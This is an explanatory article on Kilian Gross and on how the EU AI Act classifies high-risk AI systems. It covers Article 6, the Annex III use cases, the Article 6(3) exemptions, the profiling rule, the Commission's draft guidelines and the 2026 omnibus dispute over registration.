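# Kilian Gross on classifying high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

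## Kilian Gross's role and the law he explains

Kilian Gross is a German lawyer and European Commission official who led the team that drafted the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use in the EU only if they meet detailed requirements. Article 6 and two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Between 2021 and 2025 Gross explained the law at conferences, in webinars and in slide presentations, first as head of the Commission's AI policy unit and later as deputy director of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements the Act at EU level.

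### Career

Gross worked on other Commission business for two decades before moving to AI. According to the European Commission's *Daily News* (2025), he joined the Commission in 1999 after working in the German private sector, and he served in its Legal Service. A profile published by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology firms, says he was deputy and acting head of a policy unit in the energy department from February 2010, then worked in the cabinet (private office) of Commissioner Günther Oettinger from November 2015.

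On 16 January 2020, Gross took over the AI policy unit in DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department. His unit drafted the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, which, according to the OECD's profile *Kilian Gross*, presented options for encouraging the use of AI while dealing with the risks of certain uses. After a public consultation, the unit wrote the legal proposal of April 2021 and followed the negotiations until the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act. Over the same period, Gross also led the legal team for the European Chips Act.

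The AI Office opened in mid-2024, and Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) identified Gross as head of the Office's regulatory unit. That unit prepares guidance and secondary legislation and supports work on technical standards, according to IAPP's biography *Kilian Gross*. By 2025 he was also deputy director of the Office.

Gross has since moved from the AI Act to work on supercomputers, quantum technology and chips. Bitkom's *Workshop European Commission* (2025), a programme entry from the German digital industry association, still lists him at the AI Office on 17 September 2025. On 25 November the Commission appointed him director for enabling and emerging technologies, without setting a starting date. EBRAINS's biography *Kilian Gross*, for a 2025 summit on brain research, already gives his new title, so he probably changed posts around the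 end of the year. The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after his move, so they are not statements by Gross.

### His public appearances

Organisers' speaker pages, most of them titled simply *Kilian Gross*, and the Commission's event notices yield this list of appearances on the Act:

- 5 May 2021: a discussion of the newly proposed law at ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington
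- 2023: an OECD conference on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills
- 2024: a lunch debate at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim
- November 2024: a panel on "distributed enforcement" at the Brussels congress of the IAPP, the International Association of Privacy Professionals
- 28 November 2024: the European Commission's *Webinar exploring the Architecture of the AI Act* (2024), with two colleagues, on the Act's objectives, its "pyramid of risks" and its governance
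- about December 2024: Gross's slides *A Europe's vision for AI*, for a Spanish pilot of a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms try out AI systems
- about spring 2025: Gross's slides *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, for NASK, a Polish state research institute
- 17 September 2025: the Bitkom workshop
- 2025: a second IAPP congress, on the overlap between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law

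Undated speaker pages at CPDP, RegHorizon and OpenForum Europe point to further conferences.

Little of what Gross said at these events is on record. The IAPP congress of November 2024 drew more than 3,000 privacy professionals. Orrick's *IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress 2024* (2024), a law firm's report of the event, credits Gross by name with one remark, that Europe aims to become a leader in AI. The same passage says the AI Office wants to cooperate with companies and learn from them which grey areas of the Act need clarification. That may well be Gross's message too, but Orrick's lawyers do not attribute it to him, and they report nothing from him on high-risk classification. In the Spanish slides, he presents the Act as a source of legal certainty and as "innovation friendly", then turns to sandboxes.

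The NASK slides are the fullest document under his own name. They are undated, but Gross quotes a speech of 11 February 2025 and lists the code of practice for general-purpose AI as still being drafted. He covers the risk levels, the requirements for high-risk systems, the supervisors and the timetable, each in a slide or two. The wording is only partly his. The European AI Office (2025) used the same text in an April 2025 presentation for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which suggests that the office shares a stock of slides. Other people gave more detailed teaching on high-risk systems. Three of his colleagues spoke at the European Commission's *Second Webinar on the architecture of the AI Act* (2024) on 17 December, and their agenda included the requirements for high-risk systems.

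Gross speaks as an official explaining a law he helped write, so his remarks are good evidence of how the Commission wanted the public to understand the Act. He hardly discusses borderline cases, so his remarks are weak evidence about those. They also don't bind any court or regulator.

### The four levels of risk

The Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level consists of banned practices, such as social scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine of them. Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026, which covers "nudification" apps and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The second level is high-risk systems. Ulbrich (2024), a senior expert in Gross's unit, said these are permitted but must meet requirements that make them safe and trustworthy. Systems at the third level have only a duty of disclosure, and Gross's example is a chatbot that impersonates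 a human. Everything else is minimal risk. Gross, who gives spam filters and video games as examples, says the Act has no rules for this level. General-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT, fall outside the four levels and have their own obligations.

Gross gives two examples for the high-risk level, "AI in employment, medical devices". Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk, and each example falls under a different one.

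### The product route

The first route, in Article 6(1), is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It has two conditions, and a system must meet both:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the EU laws in Annex I, or it is a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market or into service.

Robot-assisted surgery is one of the European Commission's examples. Suppose a manufacturer equips a surgical robot with AI meant to stop the instrument before it cuts a blood vessel. The robot is a medical device, and medical devices law is listed in Annex I. The AI serves a safety function in the robot. If an outside body must approve the robot before sale, the AI is high-risk.

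Much depends on the definition of "safety component", which lawmakers rewrote in July 2026 through the AI omnibus, a regulation amending the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the new definition. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. In the recitals (the explanatory preamble) to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that the old wording was too unclear for providers to apply and risked including systems that did not deserve the label. They add that AI which only assists users, optimises performance or offers convenience has no safety function, and that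 being part of a regulated product does not by itself give it one.

This helps, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the recital narrows only the first half of the definition. A convenience feature may still fall under the second half if its failure could injure someone, so a manufacturer would have to consider how the feature could fail as well as what it is for.

The omnibus also removed an obvious example of this route, AI in industrial machinery. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, while only a handful of the Act's articles apply to those in Section B. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes how the omnibus moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, so manufacturers will face similar requirements under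 a different law. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission may lift individual AI Act duties where the product law already protects people at least as well.

### The use-case route

The second route, in Article 6(2), needs no regulated product and no physical danger. It applies to AI meant for one of the uses in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox groups into eight areas:

- biometrics
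- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The annex names particular uses within each of these fields, and a system must be meant for one of them to count as high-risk. They include sorting CVs for a recruiter, scoring exams, and credit scoring, which can lead to someone being refused a loan. The harm in these cases is usually an unfair decision about a person. The European Commission points out that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, which makes it hard to tell whether a rejected applicant was treated unfairly.

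The test depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends for it, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For example, a program that ranks texts by relevance is not high-risk if a company sells it for searching an archive, but it is if a company advertises it for shortlisting job applicants, unless that company can rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Gross and his colleagues summarize the principle as regulating use cases, not technology.

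### What follows from the label

Providers have to do most of the work. In the NASK slides, Gross lists what a high-risk system needs before it can go on the EU market. The provider has to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data and make sure it logs its own operation. The provider must also give clear information to the organisations that use the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system has to be accurate, reliable under difficult conditions and secure against attack.

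The list ends with a quality management system and a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the AI system meets these requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers carry out that assessment themselves for the Annex III areas other than biometrics. Under the product route, it is part of the outside assessment that the product law already requires. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. *The AI Act*, a law-firm presentation (Flöter, 2024), adds registration in an EU database. Providers that follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply, but Gross described those standards as still in preparation.

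Gross discusses cybersecurity at length, as expected for that audience. He writes that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is "by definition, not safe" under the Act. A firm therefore cannot leave security to its IT department and certify the AI separately.

After the sale, the provider must still monitor how the system performs in use, correct faults and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

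Deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally, have fewer obligations than providers. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of human oversight and keep the system's logs. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, notes that public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. A bank's recruitment department and the vendor of its screening software therefore have different obligations for the same high-risk system.

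According to Gross's governance slide, national market surveillance authorities supervise compliance with the rules for AI systems, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and a board of member states coordinates. The omnibus has since widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Businesses may still face many regulators. At the 2024 IAPP congress, one panellist counted nine authorities with AI responsibilities in Ireland, and others complained that the Act gave such authorities no mechanism for cooperating.

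A company that provides a CV-sorting tool must do all of the above, while one that provides a spam filter need do none of it. Releasing the CV-sorting tool as open source does not exempt its provider, because the Act's open-source exception does not cover high-risk systems. The duties also apply to providers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Under Article 99, breaching the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, generally whichever is higher. Capdevila and Regenhardt (2025) cite a maximum of €35 million or 7%, which applies to the banned practices.

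The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk, usually long before any authority sees the product. If it wrongly decides that the system is not, it will sell it without the assessment, documentation or CE marking that the law requires. Wrongly treating a system as high-risk is lawful but expensive, and a small firm may drop a harmless product because of it. Companies have some time to classify their systems correctly, since the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2028 for AI in regulated products.

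## Gross's case for regulating uses rather than technology

In the NASK slides, Gross summarizes his main argument for the Act's design as "No regulation of technology, but of use cases". On the same slide, he calls the Act "horizontal product safety legislation", meaning safety rules that apply across all sectors instead of to one kind of product. He adds that its rules are "commensurate to risk" and lists risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

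The AI Office shared this position. According to the OECD's profile of Gross, his unit aimed the 2021 proposal at the risks of "specific uses of AI". After Gross had left, the office's director, Lucilla Sioli (2026), still used product safety and a risk-based approach as headings in *Demystifying the AI Act*. It is safer to credit the "pyramid of risks" in the November 2024 webinar to the office than to Gross, because the European Commission's agenda does not assign topics to speakers.

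### Same software, different risks

Gross's slides do not argue at length for regulating uses rather than technology. The best argument for it is that the same software can be harmless in one job and damaging in another, so a single rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. For example, the Act bans software that reads emotions from faces or voices when it is used in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk everywhere else, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). A similar camera that only checks whether someone is drowsy generally falls outside this category, according to Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington. Face matching is normally outside the high-risk class when it unlocks a phone but inside it when it picks a stranger out of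 a crowd.

Still, the slogan fits Article 6 better than it fits the whole Act. Gross's slides include duties for general-purpose models, which apply regardless of how the models are used. The Act also covers only systems that count as AI, so a lender's handwritten scoring formula would probably escape it even if the formula turned down the same people as an AI system. And the Act comes close to regulating a technology in the case of remote biometric identification. The Commission told the German parliament in *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024), a set of written answers for a hearing, that such identification is high-risk regardless of its purpose or location.

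According to the same answers, the Act contains no labour-market policy of its own because it is product-safety law, even though it classifies hiring software as high-risk. Member states may give workers stronger protection against their employers' use of AI, but the Commission says they should not add requirements that a system must meet before sale.

### One chatbot, two jobs

Article 6 puts Gross's idea into practice by classifying systems according to their intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a chatbot, built on a general-purpose model, for drafting emails. The company describes this use in its manual and advertisements, and tells customers there not to use the chatbot to assess people. The chatbot is not high-risk. The company then launches the same chatbot, perhaps without changing its code, as a tool for ranking job applicants. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III,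 so this version is high-risk unless the exemption for low-risk systems applies.

Limiting what the tool does also makes little difference. Annex III refers to systems that "analyse and filter" job applications, and Inside Privacy reports that the Commission reads the two verbs as alternatives. A chatbot that only analyses applications and leaves the filtering to a recruiter would still fall within the listed use.

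Classification is harder when a customer uses a system for a different purpose. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into the email chatbot, against the instructions, and asks for the best ten. The Act separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the provider's classification should stand. However, the European Commission warns in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that, under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. An employer could therefore become the provider of a recruitment system without writing any software. It is unclear how much use outside the intended purpose this takes, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

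The European Commission's draft is strict with the many companies that market their chatbot as an assistant for more or less anything. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. It considers this especially likely where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's sales demonstration shows the chatbot sorting job candidates. The limits must be concrete and consistent across the manual, the contracts and the advertising.

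This departs somewhat from "no regulation of technology", because the classification of a general chatbot now depends partly on its capabilities and on which uses its provider has failed to rule out. It is also in some tension with the rule on misuse, since a use can be foreseeable without the provider intending it. The draft is the Commission's position, not Gross's, and it does not bind courts.

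The Commission also deals with systems made of several parts, including AI agents. According to Inside Privacy, it would treat components as one system where they interact and their combined output materially influences a decision in a listed use. In a hiring agent, for example, one component might extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job advertisement and a third write the shortlist. Although extracting qualifications looks like clerical work, that component could claim the exemption by itself only if it were genuinely separable and did not contribute to the high-risk purpose. This applies Gross's principle sensibly, since the applicant loses the job because of the shortlist, however many components produced it.

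### The model providers' objection

Large model providers object that the draft would make almost every general-purpose system high-risk. They argue that a general model can attempt nearly any task, so if the ability to rank applicants is enough to make a system high-risk, the Act's separate treatment of general-purpose models would be pointless. This account of their argument is second-hand, from *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* by abeldantas, who disagrees with them. He or she is a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and includes OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

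The best reply is that capability alone does not trigger the rule, because the provider must also present the system as good for everything and fail to limit it. According to abeldantas, a provider can comply for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or offer a version that actually excludes those uses. Providers already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can't claim that restricting a model is impossible.

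That comparison is fairly weak because bomb-making is a recognisable subject, whereas ranking applicants consists of reading and comparing documents, which is what customers buy a chatbot for. A filter that reliably stopped it might also stop someone comparing suppliers' bids. However, the Commission's draft calls for limits that are clearly described and consistent with the marketing, and it does not expressly require a technical block. On that reading, the providers' objection mostly fails. They could keep a general assistant out of the high-risk class, but they would have to stop selling it to recruitment departments. The objection still has some force because they would also have to exclude every listed use, across eight areas, in every document a customer might see.

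### Would fewer sectors have been better?

Gabriele Mazzini, whom interviewers introduce as the Act's lead author and who has since left the Commission, makes a broader criticism. He told Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act* that a law for all industries is hard to write precisely and "inevitably ends up being too broad". He would have started sector by sector, with very few and clearly defined high-risk uses, and built up the supervisory system gradually. He also regrets that the Act has no exemption based on turnover. He concedes that small companies can build harmful systems, but says uniform duties favour large firms that can afford the compliance work.

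Like Gross, Mazzini favors regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In a 2024 interview, Aurora Live's *Gabriele Mazzini*, he said that regulating AI "as a technology" had never made sense to him, and that he hoped other countries would adopt the risk-based approach. He doubts that the rules on foundation models, which lawmakers added after the Commission's proposal, are future-proof. He and Gross disagree about how many uses the law should have covered at first.

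The best defence of a general law is that much AI software is used in more than one sector. A hospital and a bank may buy the same program for ranking applicants. Under sectoral laws they might face different rules, or none until legislators regulated AI in their sector. Supervision under the Act is also more sectoral than Mazzini's criticism implies. The European Commission told the German parliament that product-safety authorities will normally supervise AI in the products they already oversee, as will financial supervisors for the institutions they regulate.

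Gross has responded to pressure for reform, though he has not answered Mazzini directly on record. At a POLITICO event in May 2025 he ruled out fundamental changes to the Act, according to AzVision's *EU Commission opens door for ‘targeted changes’ to AI Act* (2025), a repost of POLITICO's report. He said the Commission would first simplify how the Act works in practice and consider "targeted changes" if that was not enough. The omnibus later moved industrial machinery to its own product law, which is closer to Mazzini's position.

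### Early estimates of breadth

The breadth of the high-risk class was already in dispute before the Act was final. In its 2021 questions and answers on the proposal, the European Commission said the great majority of AI systems in the EU posed minimal risk and only a limited number were high-risk. Its impact assessment put the high-risk share at 5–15%.

In March 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tested that estimate in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. Staff took 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. Using a method developed with partner companies, they asked whether each system was AI under the drafts of the law then being negotiated, whether the law applied to it, whether the law banned it and, if not, whether it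 was high-risk.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, compared with none of the fourteen in marketing and sales. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. The doubts came from terms such as "safety component" and from questions such as when software allocates a task to a worker rather than only recommending one.

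These figures are historical and do not estimate the high-risk share today. The sample contained similar numbers of systems from each business function, regardless of each function's share of the market, and it left out AI in products and in industry-specific processes. appliedAI noted that this selection may have raised the high-risk share, and that in its discussions with EU institutions most unclear cases seemed likely to be classified as low-risk. At the time, lawmakers had not settled the exemption for low-risk systems, and they have since rewritten the definition of a safety component.

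I would not use the 18% against the Commission, since it is close to the top of the official range. The 40% of systems that could not be classified is more damaging, because the people trying to classify them worked with companies on AI every day and had a method for doing it. Their difficulty supports Mazzini's demand for more clearly defined uses more than his demand for fewer sectors.

### Harmful uses that are not on the list

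A list of uses can also be too narrow, because a use that neither route covers escapes the high-risk duties, however harmful it is. The Commission can address this by updating the list, and must consider every year whether to do so. It can add a use without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed there. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, as long as this does not reduce overall protection.

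Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the European Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review. When the Commission published the results on 20 May 2026, it proposed no change to Annex III. Many member states had told it that a change would be premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. It had also received 547 responses to a public consultation in mid-2025. About a fifth of respondents suggested additions, but the Commission counted those who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the consultation is poor evidence of satisfaction.

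The Commission's staff also reviewed 3,791 incidents recorded in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. About a tenth fell within the areas of Annex III, and many of those involved a use already listed, such as scanning CVs or identifying suspects by their faces. A "considerable number" did not clearly match any listed use, and many of these involved political disinformation. The database relies mostly on media reports from around the world and gives only short summaries, so the Commission avoided giving precise proportions. The data were a year old by the time of publication.

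Several uses are now under observation:

- therapy chatbots and AI companions
- screening of tenants, and of customers for telecoms and utilities
- insurance other than life and health, such as motor and home insurance
- debt collection
- AI in critical infrastructure that is not a safety component
- decisions on driving, firearms and explosives permits

Therapy chatbots are the most serious case. Leon Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, objects that they have caused documented deaths in Europe but fall entirely outside the high-risk class. This is slightly overstated, because a chatbot that qualifies as a medical device must meet the medical device rules, and one that reads users' emotions from biometric data may be high-risk under Annex III. The European Commission adds that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation may cover the worst products and that users must be told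 they are talking to a machine. But it accepts that most therapy chatbots match no listed use. Disclosure also does little for someone in a crisis who already knows the therapist is software.

The Commission wants more evidence before it acts, and expects to learn from enforcement once the high-risk rules apply. Enforcement will provide better evidence about listed uses than unlisted ones. The high-risk duty to report serious incidents does not cover an unlisted therapy chatbot, so evidence about it will have to come from journalists, courts and other regulators. If therapy chatbots belong to none of the eight areas, the Commission cannot add them on its own. Its review of the areas is not due until August 2028.

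## The exemptions for listed systems that pose little risk

Annex III lists AI systems by use rather than by degree of harm, so it covers a good deal of harmless software. A program that books job interviews is used for recruitment, as is one that rejects applicants. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt the interview-booking program from the high-risk class. The exemption applies only to systems classified through Annex III, so a manufacturer of medical devices cannot rely on it. No specific remark by Gross on the exemption has turned up in written accounts of his talks, so the interpretation below is the Commission's, mostly from its draft guidelines of May 2026.

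### The general test

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to the Act's preamble, a system materially influences the outcome if it affects the substance of the decision, and so the outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. To be exempt, a system must meet at least one of four conditions.

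Under the European Commission's draft, a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of risk under the general test, even if some risk remains, and a system that meets none of them cannot qualify by another argument. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, concludes that there appears to be no general exemption for harmless systems. So a company can't get its tool for ranking applicants out of the high-risk class by proving that the tool is unusually accurate.

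The general test still matters because the Commission uses it to interpret the conditions. The Commission reads them narrowly, as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the requirement that a system should not materially influence the decision. This is slightly awkward for a provider, which doesn't have to assess risk separately but can't assume its product is exempt just because it seems to match the wording of a condition.

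### The four conditions

A system may qualify if the provider intends it to do one of these things:

1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the listed uses

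A narrow procedural task changes the form or location of information without judging it. The preamble gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and finding duplicates. The European Commission would exempt visa-processing software that scans files, puts them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The software would lose the exemption if it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", since that is a judgement about what the official should read.

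A system meets the condition on improving human work only if a person has already finished the activity and produced a result. The system may then refine that result but not replace it with a materially different one. The Commission points out that lawmakers wrote "improve" and not "review". An AI assistant that tidies the language of a manager's finished promotion report would qualify, but software that checks someone's plan and proposes a substantially different one would not.

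The exemption for pattern detection allows the system a larger role, letting it compare a finished assessment with earlier ones and prompt someone to reconsider. The preamble gives the example of software that finds anomalies in how a teacher grades. Such software may report that an essay's grade looks out of line and explain the discrepancy, but it may not infer criteria from old grades and propose a new grade. The person who follows up must review both the alert and what the teacher originally considered.

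Preparatory tasks come before the assessment, whereas a procedural task can also take place during it. Typical preparatory tasks are indexing, searching and linking files. Whether a task counts as preparatory depends on how close it is to the final decision. In a benefits office, software that shows an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines would qualify, because it supplies general information. It would not qualify if it recommended how to decide a particular applicant's case.

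Keeping a person in charge is not enough for an exemption, as Data Protection Report stresses. Human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory or procedural, but requiring a person to sign off does not change what a ranking tool does.

### The profiling rule

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, and the European Commission divides it into three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. AI systems always meet the first element, so disputes will be about the other two. Classifying people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve evaluation. Customs software does not profile people when it estimates a shipment's risk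 from its route, container number and payment method, because it is evaluating the goods and not a person.

Profiling can rule out an exemption even when the person profiled is not the person the decision concerns. In its recruitment examples, the Commission would exempt software that audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data, under the condition on pattern detection. It would not exempt software that looks for departures from earlier hiring patterns while evaluating the interviewers' personal characteristics, because that software profiles the interviewers.

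In recruitment, this rule probably determines the outcome in more cases than the four conditions do, because almost any tool that assesses applicants evaluates their personal data.

### One recruitment product, three functions

Suppose a company sells recruiters a program that converts CVs to one format, sorts them by topic and then ranks the candidates. The program is intended for recruitment, which is a listed use, so the company needs the exemption to avoid the high-risk duties.

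The European Commission says that software that only converts applications from one file format to another may be performing a preparatory task. The work also fits the description of a narrow procedural task. The software handles personal data but does not evaluate anyone. If the company sold only this function, it could claim the exemption.

Whether a program that sorts CVs by topic is exempt depends on what "topic" means. If the program files a CV under "accounting" because the applicant applied for an accounting job, it closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of exempt software, which sorts school applications by the grade applied for. If the program infers from the whole CV that someone is "management material", it evaluates that person's abilities, which is profiling.

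Some cases in between are harder. The program might put the CV of a nurse who has retrained as a programmer in the healthcare folder, and a recruiter who opens only the software folder would never see it. The program would then have affected her chances without scoring her. None of the Commission's recruitment examples quite settles this case. A cautious provider would let applicants choose their own category.

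Ranking job candidates meets none of the four conditions for exemption. It involves judgement, so it is not merely procedural. It does not improve finished human work or compare past decisions. It is not preparatory either, because it produces a specific evaluation of each candidate. Ranking is also profiling, so it would be high-risk even if it met one of the conditions. The Commission treats such tools as high-risk even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is still a primary input to their decision.

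Because the Commission treats connected components as one system, the whole program, including the converter, is high-risk when sold as one product. The company could sell the converter separately, but it would have a weak case for the exemption if it advertised the converter as a companion to its ranking tool.

The exemption is less clear for search software. The Commission would exempt software that organises the information in CVs into a database that recruiters can search. It would not exempt a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, and returns a shortlist from the agency's own CVs and the web. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for "Java, five years" also gets a list of names. Presumably the difference is that the sourcing tool identifies matching people, while the database only retrieves what the recruiter asks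 for. Modern search software does both, so the final guidelines would be more useful if they defined the boundary between the two.

### Examples from other offices and courts

The draft contains similar pairs for other areas. This table sets some of the European Commission's exempt examples beside ones it considers high-risk.

| Area | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Gives applicants a risk score after a background check |
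| Employment | Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter | Works out the required qualifications itself |
| Public benefits | Tells a case handler facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | Answers the handler's legal questions about that applicant's eligibility |
| Public benefits | Summarises medical reports for a handler, who must review the relevant information in them | Flags applications for possible fraud, which a person then investigates |
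| Justice | Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Justice | Proofreads a judgment that a judge has drafted | Suggests how precedents apply to the facts of a case |

Most of these examples are sensible. The fraud example is strict but well reasoned, because the flag can delay or suspend a payment that someone needs to live on, even though a person makes the final decision.

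The exemption for medical summaries is the most doubtful. A claimant could lose a benefit because the summary left out a diagnosis. The Commission relies on the case handler's duty to review the reports, but an office buys a summarising tool so that its staff can read less. The Commission is also more careful about summaries in court, and it is hard to see why a summary in a benefits office deserves less caution. It places software that transcribes hearings outside the listed use, but says this could change if software then summarises or selects the key arguments.

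Under the condition on improving human work, the Commission would exempt software that compares a judge's draft judgment with the case file and lists factual points the draft seems to have missed. The judge might then change the ruling itself, not just its style, but the exemption is still defensible as long as the software does not suggest how to resolve those points.

Some tools, such as one that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, need no exemption because they fall outside the listed uses. The provider of such a tool has no duties under Article 6(4), while the provider of an exempt interview scheduler must document its assessment and register the system.

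### The provider judges its own case

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption, without needing an authority's approval in advance. It must document its assessment before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission expects the document to cover the system's intended purpose, the listed use it falls under, which exemption condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. If the assessment is correct, the high-risk duties do not apply to the provider or its customers.

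Market surveillance authorities can correct a wrong decision by requesting the assessment, evaluating the system and requiring the provider to bring it into compliance. They can also fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules. This intent may be difficult to show, because the provider can often say that it read "narrow" or "preparatory" more generously than the authority did.

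Civil society groups object to this arrangement. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital-rights network EDRi and groups including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, calls Article 6(3) a "huge victory" for industry lobbyists in the original negotiations. The groups argue that the Act gives companies wide discretion to exempt themselves, and that outsiders need enough information to check how companies use that discretion.

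Lawyers who advise companies read the exemption as much narrower. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), it is for systems "at the margins", and the draft significantly reduces the room for interpretation. The two descriptions can both be true, because the draft leaves little room for a careful provider, but a careless one can still claim the exemption wrongly if nobody notices. The European Commission can also add to the conditions or modify them by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure.

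### The fight over registration

Article 49(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers that exempted a system to register it in an EU database. Authorities and the public can use the database to trace these systems, and the European Commission encourages customers to consult it before they buy. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

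The Commission proposed in the AI omnibus to abolish this duty. A Council of the European Union document describes the proposal as "reducing the registration burden", although it would remove the duty entirely. The German AI industry association KIBV (2026) had campaigned for the removal and welcomed it. Industry's complaint is fair, because a small firm that sells only an interview scheduler would have to register it even though the product is not high-risk by the Act's own standard.

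Member states asked the Commission to justify the change. Its answers, in the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to a Council working group on 9 January, included these:

- Removing the duty would cut costs while strong safeguards remained.
- The conditions for the exemption would stay the same, so legal certainty would not suffer.
- Companies with exempt systems would no longer risk penalties for failing to register them.
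- The coming guidelines would explain what the provider's own documentation should contain.

These reasons are not very persuasive. The point about penalties would justify abolishing every duty, since abolishing a duty always removes the risk of breaching it. Member states had also asked whether the Commission had considered ways to save costs while keeping systems traceable. The Commission replied that removal was proportionate, but named no alternative. When asked whether it could make a documentation template binding, it said it lacked the legal power and saw no need.

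EDRi and its partners identified the main weakness. Without registration, the only record of an exemption claim would be a document in the provider's files. An authority could ask for that document, but might not know that the system existed or that the provider had made the claim.

Lawmakers largely accepted this. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU both restored the duty in the negotiations, with simpler content. In the recitals to the adopted omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

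However, the omnibus deletes two items from the register entry: the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still names the provider and the system, and states the system's intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A rejected job applicant could find out that a company thinks its CV software performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. A researcher could not tell from the entry whether the software is available in Portugal.

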